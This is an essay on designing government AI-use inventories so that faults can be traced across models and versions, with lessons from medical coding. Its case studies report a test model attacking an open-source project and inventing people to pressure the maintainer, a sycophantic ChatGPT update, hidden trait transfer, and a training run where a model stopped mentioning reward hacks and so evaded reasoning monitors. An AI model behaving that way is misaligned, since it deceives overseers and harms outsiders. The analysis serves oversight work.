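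In the most serious case, without being told to deceive anyone, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security staff noticed the incident because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. If the agent had not used the anonymity network, the attack might have continued longer.

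AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then looked for the causes of the incident and concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

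The model's answers also did not match its actions. When researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it usually said the attack would do harm. It still attacked when they let it continue the task with the same evidence. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

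An inventory would probably have recorded none of this. The federal inventory does not cover tests inside companies, and its research exemption might have excluded a similar test at a US agency. The EU database omits most testing done before a system goes on sale. If an agency later bought a product running on one of these models, its inventory entry would give the product's purpose and supplier, but the form would have no question about how the model had behaved in tests.

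Incident databases could include these cases because the tests affected outsiders. The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay within testing. If Mythos 5 had attacked a convincing copy of the same company instead, its behavior would have been just as worrying, but the event would probably not have counted as an incident.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

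OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

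The result conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The case is similar to reward hacking because OpenAI had collected user ratings as a sign of whether answers were useful, and the model got good ratings partly by pleasing people.

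OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so nothing connected the testers' unease to a named risk. It released the update because users had responded well.

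Staff then watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

An inventory entry for ChatGPT would have looked the same before, during and after these events, because the supplier, product and purpose had not changed. A field for the model would not have helped, because both versions were called GPT-4o. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. It did not actively announce the April update, and later admitted that its release notes had given too little information. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model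 into revealing its system prompt, then compared it with the one in use after the rollback.

The dates would still matter to a customer after OpenAI fixed the problem. Suppose a clerk in the invented housing office asked the chat assistant on April 28 whether a refusal letter was fair, and the assistant praised it. If the assistant ran on the faulty version, the office might want to recheck the letter. It would need to know which version was in use that day, and an annual inventory could not record a change that lasted less than a week.

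Versions can differ greatly. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved in the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
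| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

The simple average for the five Anthropic models is about 14%, which is not close to the rate for any of them. Readers can therefore learn little about this risk from the supplier's name, and little more from "Mythos" without a version number.

Two models can have the same attack rate for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. The main reason in Opus 5.5's written reasoning was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while the main reason in GPT-5.5's was practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking was easier.

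The low rates for newer Anthropic models may mean that these models are better aligned, or that they behaved well because they more often recognised that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed. GPT-6 Astra's rate is uncertain because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network.

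### Traits and errors that models share

Developers often train one model on text produced by another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits not mentioned in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The researchers train a "student" model on the remaining sequences and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues reported the same effect when the teacher was misaligned. They did not observe it when teacher and student came from different base models.

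If this happened in commercial systems, two suppliers' products might share a hidden trait because both were built from the same base model and one was trained on the other's output. An inventory that listed only the suppliers would make the products look unrelated. To see the connection, an analyst would need each product's model lineage, including the source of its training data.

Later work suggests that the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it mainly in two small models with public weights. The researchers used LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

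Whether the trait was visible also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without the training. Two inventory entries could therefore list the same model with different system prompts, and the trait might be visible in only one.

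Nief and colleagues could not determine whether the effect is equally fragile in large commercial models. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its model-training service for customers works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may also become more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the transfer. These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, such as a favorite animal or color, and do not show that harmful traits have spread between products in use.

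*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

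This limits what a record of shared origin can reveal. An office might use one company's model to check another's work, and its inventory would correctly show that the two have different origins, but both models could still miss the same problems. In AISI's reruns of the attack on the open-source project, six of the seven models, some from Anthropic and others from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

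Knowing a model's origin also does not always explain its behavior. Anthropic has complete records of how it trained Mythos 5, and its researchers examined models and training data back to the Claude 4 series, but they could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

Many entries in the federal inventory depend on a shared commercial product, including 102 uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. Suppose each of these has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, at least one use will fail in about 64% of months, and more than five will almost never fail in the same month. If instead every failure comes from a faulty update that reaches all 102, nothing will fail in 99% of months, and all 102 will fail at once in the remaining 1%. Both cases average about one failure a month, so an agency that knew only the average could not tell whether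 it faced occasional isolated failures or a rare failure of all 102 uses at once.

The risk probably lies between these extremes. The 102 uses may not all run on the same version, and the tasks differ between offices, so a fault could affect only some of them. Sycophancy, for example, would matter more where staff ask for advice than where they transcribe meetings.

### A warning sign that faded in training

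Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers search this text for signs of reward hacking, such as a remark that changing the test would be easier than fixing the program. Shortcuts that the model mentions are therefore an easy category to count.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where that category shrank but the behavior did not. In a small training run that did not contribute to any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

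| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who counted only words about hacking would have reported a 61% improvement. The solutions suggest that hacking became more common.

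The two measures based on hacks give a rough estimate of how many hacks the model mentioned and how many it did not. If signs of hacking rose in proportion to actual hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen by 10%, from about 89 to 80, which is still most of the total. The number it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

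A similar run suggests that the penalty caused the change. In that run, the reasoning did not affect the score, and the model wrote about hacking at roughly the same rate throughout. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from one small run and may not apply to larger models, and signs of hacking in a solution are an imperfect measure of hacking.

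Google found the problem by comparing two records of the same behavior, the reasoning and the solutions. The count of pneumonia deaths had also fallen without any improvement in health, but because of a new coding rule. In Google's case, the rule could stay the same because training had changed the text it was applied to. Bridge coding would not have detected this, since both the old and new schemes would have been applied to the same altered text.

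The Anthropic incident revealed another weakness of categories that depend on a model's own account. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the monitor classified the targets as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A count of flagged transcripts would therefore have been too low, as it would have been for Google's model, which left out the warning sign.

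A typical AI inventory would not have included Google's training run. If a later product had the same tendency to take shortcuts, its entry would not show it, because inventories do not record how often a system does this. A company that added this figure could make its inventory more misleading if it counted shortcuts only from the model's reasoning, because the model that disclosed the least there might appear to be the safest.

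### Are inventories the wrong place to look?

This supports a serious objection to the idea that better inventories would help detect misalignment. An inventory is a list of systems, and people find misaligned behavior by watching what systems do. AISI would not have learned of the attack from a more detailed entry for Mythos 5, and OpenAI could not have learned from any entry for ChatGPT that its new reward signal was a mistake.

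The organisations involved seem to have drawn the same conclusion. AISI tightened control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can stop a running test. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Anthropic added tests based on the incidents and improved its monitoring. None of their accounts lists a better inventory among the remedies. An agency that spent months filling in more inventory fields might have less staff time to check how its systems behave.

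Medicine provides a precedent, because doctors noticed AIDS before any disease code for it existed. According to a short history the CDC published in 2001, its weekly bulletin reported on June 5, 1981, that five previously healthy young men in Los Angeles had developed *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that normally affects people with weak immune systems. Two had died. The report prompted doctors in New York, San Francisco and other cities to report similar cases. At about the same time, the CDC's drug unit, the only US supplier of pentamidine, began to receive requests for the drug from doctors who also had young male patients with this pneumonia.

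The death statistics could not have revealed the new disease so early. Until 1987, the US had no separate code for deaths from HIV, so coders recorded them under other headings, including immune deficiency, some cancers and the pneumonia itself. Someone who looked only at totals would have seen small increases in several unrelated categories.

Still, one of the clues came from an administrative record. The drug unit handled every request for pentamidine in the country, so its records brought together patients whose doctors had never heard of one another. The unit sorted its work by drug, which for this disease grouped cases much better than the existing codes for causes of death. AISI's alert similarly came from a record of network traffic that nobody had designed to detect misalignment.

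Alert doctors had noticed the disease, but the CDC soon needed a category to learn who else had it and how it spread. In June 1981 it formed a team to look for risk factors and write a case definition, so that doctors across the country would count cases the same way. Within 18 months, epidemiologists had identified all the major risk factors, and in March 1983 the CDC issued advice on prevention, before anyone had established the cause.

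### Finding where else the same model runs

An inventory could be similarly useful after somebody discovers a failure. If testers report that a certain version of a model attacks outsiders or flatters users, every organisation that has the model needs to know where it is running. A list of uses could show this, as in the invented housing office, if it had a column for the model and its version.

Only indirect evidence supports this reply. Anthropic's search for further incidents relied on a list of runs with internet access, and it missed an incident when the first list was incomplete. Those were one company's test records, but a government searching its inventory for a faulty model could make the same error. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, the public inventory could identify only the uses whose entries happened to mention Claude. No one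 in either case compared how long the search took with a better list and with a worse one.

The ChatGPT case supports the reply less. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, so it could restore the old version for everyone without knowing who the users were or what they were doing. A customer's inventory adds little to the repair of such products, though it could later help an agency review work that staff had done with the faulty version. The inventory would matter more when customers run their own copies of a model, because the developer cannot replace those.

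Listing every use of a faulty model could also cause false alarms. Anthropic thinks the behavior in its four incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Released products also have safeguards that the tests had turned off. Anthropic found that the filters in one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. An agency that suspended every tool built on Mythos 5 might lose many that posed little danger. Searching only for that model would also miss others with a weaker form of the same tendency. Officials deciding which uses to check first would need to know which model each system ran on, what it could do without approval, and which safeguards it had.

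No known study has measured whether an inventory's design affects how soon people detect misalignment or how many affected systems they find after a warning. The claim that a better inventory would help is inferred from cases like these and from experience in medicine. The claim is more plausible for tracing a known fault than for noticing a new one, because in all four cases somebody had to observe the behavior before there was anything to look up.

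## How could an inventory be designed so that its records can be regrouped later?

Officials who design an AI inventory cannot know which grouping will matter later. In the example of the 1,000 deployments, sorting failures by use hid a fault in one model version, and sorting them by version would also have hidden a fault in one use. Officials can avoid choosing one grouping in advance by recording each fact separately, so that an analyst can re-sort the entries once a fault appears. Medicine has developed several ways to do this.

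### Identifiers that outlast names

An analyst can compare entries from different years only if each AI use keeps the same identifier. Cimino, in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that the meaning of a medical concept must never change once created. One of his examples is "non-A-non-B hepatitis", an old diagnosis for cases that the two known viruses did not explain. The concept should not have been renamed "hepatitis C" when that virus was discovered, because some patients who received the diagnosis in 1980 may have had something else. The old concept therefore has to stay in the vocabulary even if doctors stop using it.

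Cimino also recommends identifiers with no built-in meaning. If a disease's code begins with the number of its chapter, editors cannot move the disease to another chapter without making the code wrong. An AI inventory would have the same problem with an identifier like "HOUSING-HIGH-07", because offices reorganise and risk labels change.

ICD-11, the revision of the ICD that WHO adopted in 2019, gives every concept a permanent identifier. The editors of SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for patient records, usually give a reason when they retire a concept, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. An AI inventory could similarly mark an old entry as "renamed", "merged" or "split" and give the identifier of whatever replaced it.

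Publishing the identifiers that OMB already requires would take very little work, and researchers would no longer have to match entries by name, as Brookings did. Agencies would still need a rule for when a changed system becomes a new entry. They could keep the same identifier for as long as the system's purpose stays the same, and record any change of product or model with its date.

### One set of records, many lists

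According to *Rare diseases in ICD11*, ICD-10 gives each disease only one place so that statisticians don't count it twice. This is awkward for diseases that belong in several places. Stomach cancer, for example, is in the chapter on cancers, so someone who adds up the chapter on digestive diseases will miss it.

ICD-11 keeps its concepts separate from the lists people use for counting. Chute and Çelik (2022), in *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*, describe a network of about 70,000 concepts, called the Foundation, in which stomach cancer is grouped under both cancers and digestive diseases. To make a list for statistics, editors choose one parent for each concept, so that each appears only once. They can choose different parents for another list, such as one for family doctors or skin specialists. All the lists draw on the same concepts, so an analyst can move between them.

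Coders can also attach "extension codes" to a main code, for example to record how severe a disease is or which part of the body it affects. This greatly reduces the number of main codes that ICD-11 needs, according to *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification*.

An AI inventory could record five facts about each entry in the same way:

- the use
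- the product
- the model and its version
- the tools and permissions, meaning what the system can reach, such as email or a payment system
- the degree of autonomy, meaning which steps it can take without a person's approval

Recording the use, model and degree of autonomy in separate fields takes far fewer labels than naming every combination. With 20 uses, 10 models and 4 degrees of autonomy, separate fields would need 34 labels, while a single list would need up to 800. The UK records already include part of this design, with fields for the model and its version.

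Drug safety researchers have some evidence that separate properties make searching easier. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues, 2019) reports a pilot in which eight people looked for the MedDRA terms relevant to five medical conditions. Some searches used the ordinary MedDRA browser, and others a tool that searched by properties such as body part and type of damage. With the tool, precision (the share of chosen terms that were relevant) was 27% higher, and recall (the share of relevant terms that people found) 34% higher.

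Somebody has to record the properties, and that takes a lot of work. Bousquet and colleagues used their software to help a curator define 1,935 terms, but concluded that defining all of MedDRA by hand would take too much time. ICD-11's designers planned formal definitions for the whole Foundation but have completed little more than 3,000. An AI inventory has far fewer entries than MedDRA has terms, but its entries change more often.

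### Groupings prepared in advance

Separate facts are useful only if analysts know which ones to combine. Drug regulators prepare some combinations in advance, such as the Standardised MedDRA Queries. The FDA's Office of New Drugs wanted groupings better suited to drugs still in trials, so it developed 104 of its own. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

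One of these custom queries combines the terms for insomnia, such as "initial insomnia" and "early morning awakening", which analysts would otherwise count separately. Each query has a narrow version for terms that almost certainly indicate the condition and a broad version that adds terms that only suggest it. The narrow query for depression includes "major depression", while the broad one adds "crying" and "apathy". The FDA does not expect to act on a broad result alone, but may ask for more information because of it.

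An AI incident database could have a similar query for deception. The narrow version would return incidents such as an agent reporting a test it never ran. The broad version might add missing logs and unexplained changes to test files. An inventory could have a query for systems that can alter software without approval, which would group coding assistants, security tools and some help-desk agents.

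The FDA's queries include cases regardless of their supposed cause. The query for pancreatitis includes alcoholic pancreatitis, because an investigator who knows that a patient used to drink may blame alcohol when the drug was the cause. For the same reason, a query for deception should include false reports that staff attributed to an ordinary software bug.

Proestel and colleagues checked the queries against 459 trials. For each query, they compared patients taking drugs already known to cause the condition with patients in control groups. The condition was more common among patients taking the drugs for 93% of the narrow queries and 94% of the broad ones. This is a low standard because a useless query would pass about half the time by chance. They have not yet compared the queries with searches for individual terms, so it is unclear how many additional harms the queries reveal.

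The work took more than 80 FDA reviewers, and groupings need revision whenever MedDRA changes. A single grouping also can't serve every purpose. Große-Michaelis, Proestel and colleagues (2022), in *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*, compare two groupings for sudden kidney failure. The one for detecting signals has 19 terms, including "dialysis", while the one they propose for drug labels has two, because doctors reading a label need to know exactly what happened. An AI supplier might similarly search its incidents with a broad grouping and warn customers with a narrow one.

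### Keeping the original words

Nobody can prepare a grouping for an unforeseen problem, so when such a problem appears, analysts need the original account, as they did for fentanyl and for the suicidal events in the paroxetine trials.

Xylazine, an animal sedative now often found with illegal fentanyl, is a more recent example. It shares an ICD-10 code with levetiracetam, an epilepsy medicine. In *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Xylazine*, Spencer, Cisewski and colleagues (2023) searched the wording of death certificates and found that US overdose deaths involving xylazine rose from 102 in 2018 to 3,468 in 2021.

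Researchers can also improve the search after the records are written. In *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026) used a program with an updated list of search terms to search the records for every year from 2017 to 2023. Their xylazine count for 2021 was 3,501, slightly higher than the earlier figure, though late additions to the records may explain some of the difference. Because they searched all the years in the same way, the new terms did not create a false jump in the trend.

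To search free text, the program has to recognise misspellings such as "cocaien" and ignore phrases such as "not drug related". The text can also be incomplete. Certifiers named at least one drug or class of drugs in only 88% of overdose deaths in 2017, compared with 96% in 2023, so part of the recorded rise in deaths involving some drugs may come from more complete certificates.

OMB's form asks agencies to describe each use in their own words, but not to describe any failures. An inventory could link each entry to staff's accounts of problems and, where possible, to transcripts like those that let Anthropic reclassify its cybersecurity incidents. Transcripts may contain personal data or secrets, so an organisation might need to restrict access to them and delete them after a set time. Deleting them would prevent anyone from using them to reclassify the events later.

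### Checking changed labels and "other"

When officials change the definition of a label, the same reviewers could apply the old and new definitions to a sample of entries, as in bridge coding. OMB's 2025 instructions do not include this step.

Suppose reviewers check 400 random entries, 50 of which have the label under the old definition. Under the new definition, eight of these lose the label and two other entries gain it, leaving 44. The comparability ratio is 44 ÷ 50, or 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.00. At 15 minutes per entry, each reviewer would need 100 hours. Reviewing every entry that had the old label, and sampling only the rest, would give a more precise estimate.

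Agencies can also change a label while the definition stays the same, as several did around the April 2026 deadline. An inventory could keep the old label, the date of the change, the reason for it, and any earlier answers about safeguards. A second official could review each downgrade, which should be manageable because Brookings found only 32 among the entries it matched.

Cimino would ban "not elsewhere classified" as a category, because its meaning depends on which other categories exist. If an inventory put agents under "other" one year and gave them their own category the next, the two years' totals for "other" would cover different things.

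ICD-11 has a less drastic solution. Software adds "other" groups to the lists used for counting, but not to the Foundation. A rare disease can therefore fall under "other" in one list and still keep its own identity. An AI inventory could also keep the full description of every entry and define "other" separately for each report. Someone should still read the entries grouped under "other", perhaps every three months, to see whether several have something in common.

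### Recording where models come from

An agency can record that a product runs on a certain model, but it usually does not know how the developer built that model. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a public map of the links between datasets, models and applications. In March 2023 the map had 356 links between 262 such items. A reader could use it to find products that depend on a given model.

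The map could include only what people outside the companies knew. Its entries for GPT-4 and Claude listed no dependencies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed so little. Bommasani and colleagues also recognised that the map would be hard to keep up to date and that companies might have reasons not to help.

A newer proposal, *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), traces everything that went into a single family of models. It distinguishes 13 kinds of link, such as further training of an existing model or using one model to write training data for another. The researchers mapped 15 families by hand and found 2,778 links, some up to nine steps back from the finished model.

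Some links surprised even the developers. The makers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but a Llama model had rewritten some of the questions in OLMo's training data several steps earlier. In a case that arose outside any experiment, Anthropic discovered that an early version of its commercial model Claude 4 was repeating falsehoods generated by Claude 3, because Claude 3's output had accidentally got into the training data.

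Model maps also depend on what developers disclose. The map for OLMo 3 has 681 items, while the one for Claude 4 has 56, so a small map may only mean the developer published less. The maps do not cover products built on the finished model. If a model had a fault, an agency would need its own inventory to find where it uses that model, and a model map to see which other models might share the fault.

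### Identifying agents

When many agents run on the same model, the model's name does not show which agent did something. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an investigator look up the history of one plane as well as its model. With these identifiers, an investigator could link an incident to one instance, to one version of the system or to all versions.

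An identifier could also show which agent created another, so a company would not have to decide in advance whether to count short-lived agents separately.

Attackers might forge an identifier or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can help prevent this, but Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, mainly where agents handle money or contact people. They think services should still accept agents without identifiers.

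*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a proposed registry that links each agent's permanent identifier to its model version and configuration, and gives each agent a named human owner. An organisation's own identifiers may mean nothing elsewhere, so *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests matching them to global ones.

Governments have begun to take up the idea. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and in February NIST started an agent standards initiative that includes a concept paper on identity, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and stated capabilities, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Chinese standards for agent identity codes are in development.

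*AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process of giving authority to an agent, and no US federal law on AI identity. The EU database is of limited help because it does not connect an entry to what the system does when it runs. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it also probably leaves out most agents.

### An entry for a coding assistant

Suppose a federal housing agency has a coding assistant, Product A, that runs on Model M. None of the assistant's uses is high-impact, so the agency reports it only under the common use "generating code". The table compares that merged record with a possible entry for one team in late June.

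| Field | Merged federal record | Extended entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Not recorded | U-412 |
| Use | Generating code | Maintaining the software that calculates rent subsidies |
| Product | Not recorded | Product A |
| Model and version | Not recorded | Model M, version 4.2 |
| Tools and permissions | Not recorded | Can edit files and run tests; cannot release software |
| Autonomy | Not recorded | A programmer approves each change |
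| Risk label | Not high-impact | Not high-impact; label has never changed |
| Problems, in staff's words | Not recorded | "It said the tests passed, but the log shows it never ran them." |

The agency also keeps a log of the versions behind each use:

| Use | Product | Version of Model M | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-412: rent subsidy software | A | 4.1 | March 3 | June 9 |
| U-412: rent subsidy software | A | 4.2 | June 10 | July 1 |
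| U-412: rent subsidy software | A | 4.3 | July 2 | Still running |
| U-413: public website | A | 4.1 | March 3 | Still running |
| U-520: sorting tenants' complaints | B | 4.2 | June 20 | Still running |

In July the developer announces that version 4.2 sometimes reports tests that it has not run. Staff can find every affected use with a short database query, which selects the rows of the log with that model and version:

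```
SELECT use, product, from_date, to_date
FROM version_log
WHERE model = 'M' AND version = '4.2'
```

The query returns U-412 and U-520. The rent subsidy team no longer has the faulty version, but needs to recheck the code it wrote between June 10 and July 1. The complaints tool still has the faulty version. A search for Product A would have missed the complaints tool, which is a different product, and returned the website, which never ran version 4.2. After running the query, staff could look up what each system can do without approval, and would probably start with the complaints tool if it can close a case by itself.

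### Burden and secrecy

Without OMB's merging rule, an agency with 200 teams, each with ten common uses, would have to file 2,000 entries. It could instead list each combination of product and model version once for each use. If the 200 teams share three coding assistants, each on one version, "generating code" needs only three rows. The agency could reserve the full set of fields for systems that can act without approval or reach sensitive data, but it would then take longer to trace a fault in a use that had seemed harmless.

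Software could fill in some fields. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, argue that inventories based on staff reports are always incomplete, because a developer can start using a new model without telling anyone. They propose a system that reads the logs many companies already keep of which models their programs call, and adds any missing AI to the inventory. The system would find only AI that appears in those logs, which may not include a purchased product that calls its model from the supplier's computers.

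More detailed records could also help attackers. A public list of offices with a faulty version would show them which offices to target, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Detailed records could threaten privacy too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a Chinese system that links agents to people with verified identities, and warns of the loss of privacy if platforms can always see who is behind an agent.

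An inventory can be useful without being fully public. OMB already tells agencies to withhold only the sensitive details of an entry and publish the rest, so an agency could keep model versions in its internal records. A supplier that treats its choice of model as a trade secret could give each version a meaningless code and tell customers the code of any version found to be faulty. Customers could still query their records for that code, but they could not tell that two suppliers' products shared a model unless a regulator knew what the codes meant.

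### Silent updates and false confidence

The query works only if the version log is right, and suppliers can update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Agencies could write contracts that require suppliers to tell them about updates. If a supplier refuses, a dated entry reading "supplier would not say" is more useful than a blank or a guess. Staff could also ask a product the same test questions every week and record when its answers change noticeably, though this would not tell them which version they had.

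A completed form may also make people too confident. An official might copy last year's answers, or a supplier might name the wrong version, and the query would then miss a faulty system without any sign of error. Random checks against contracts and logs would help measure how common such mistakes are. But if auditors checked 50 entries and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. In an inventory the size of the federal one, that would be more than 200 wrong entries. After a serious warning, an agency would therefore still need to ask suppliers directly about products the query did not return.
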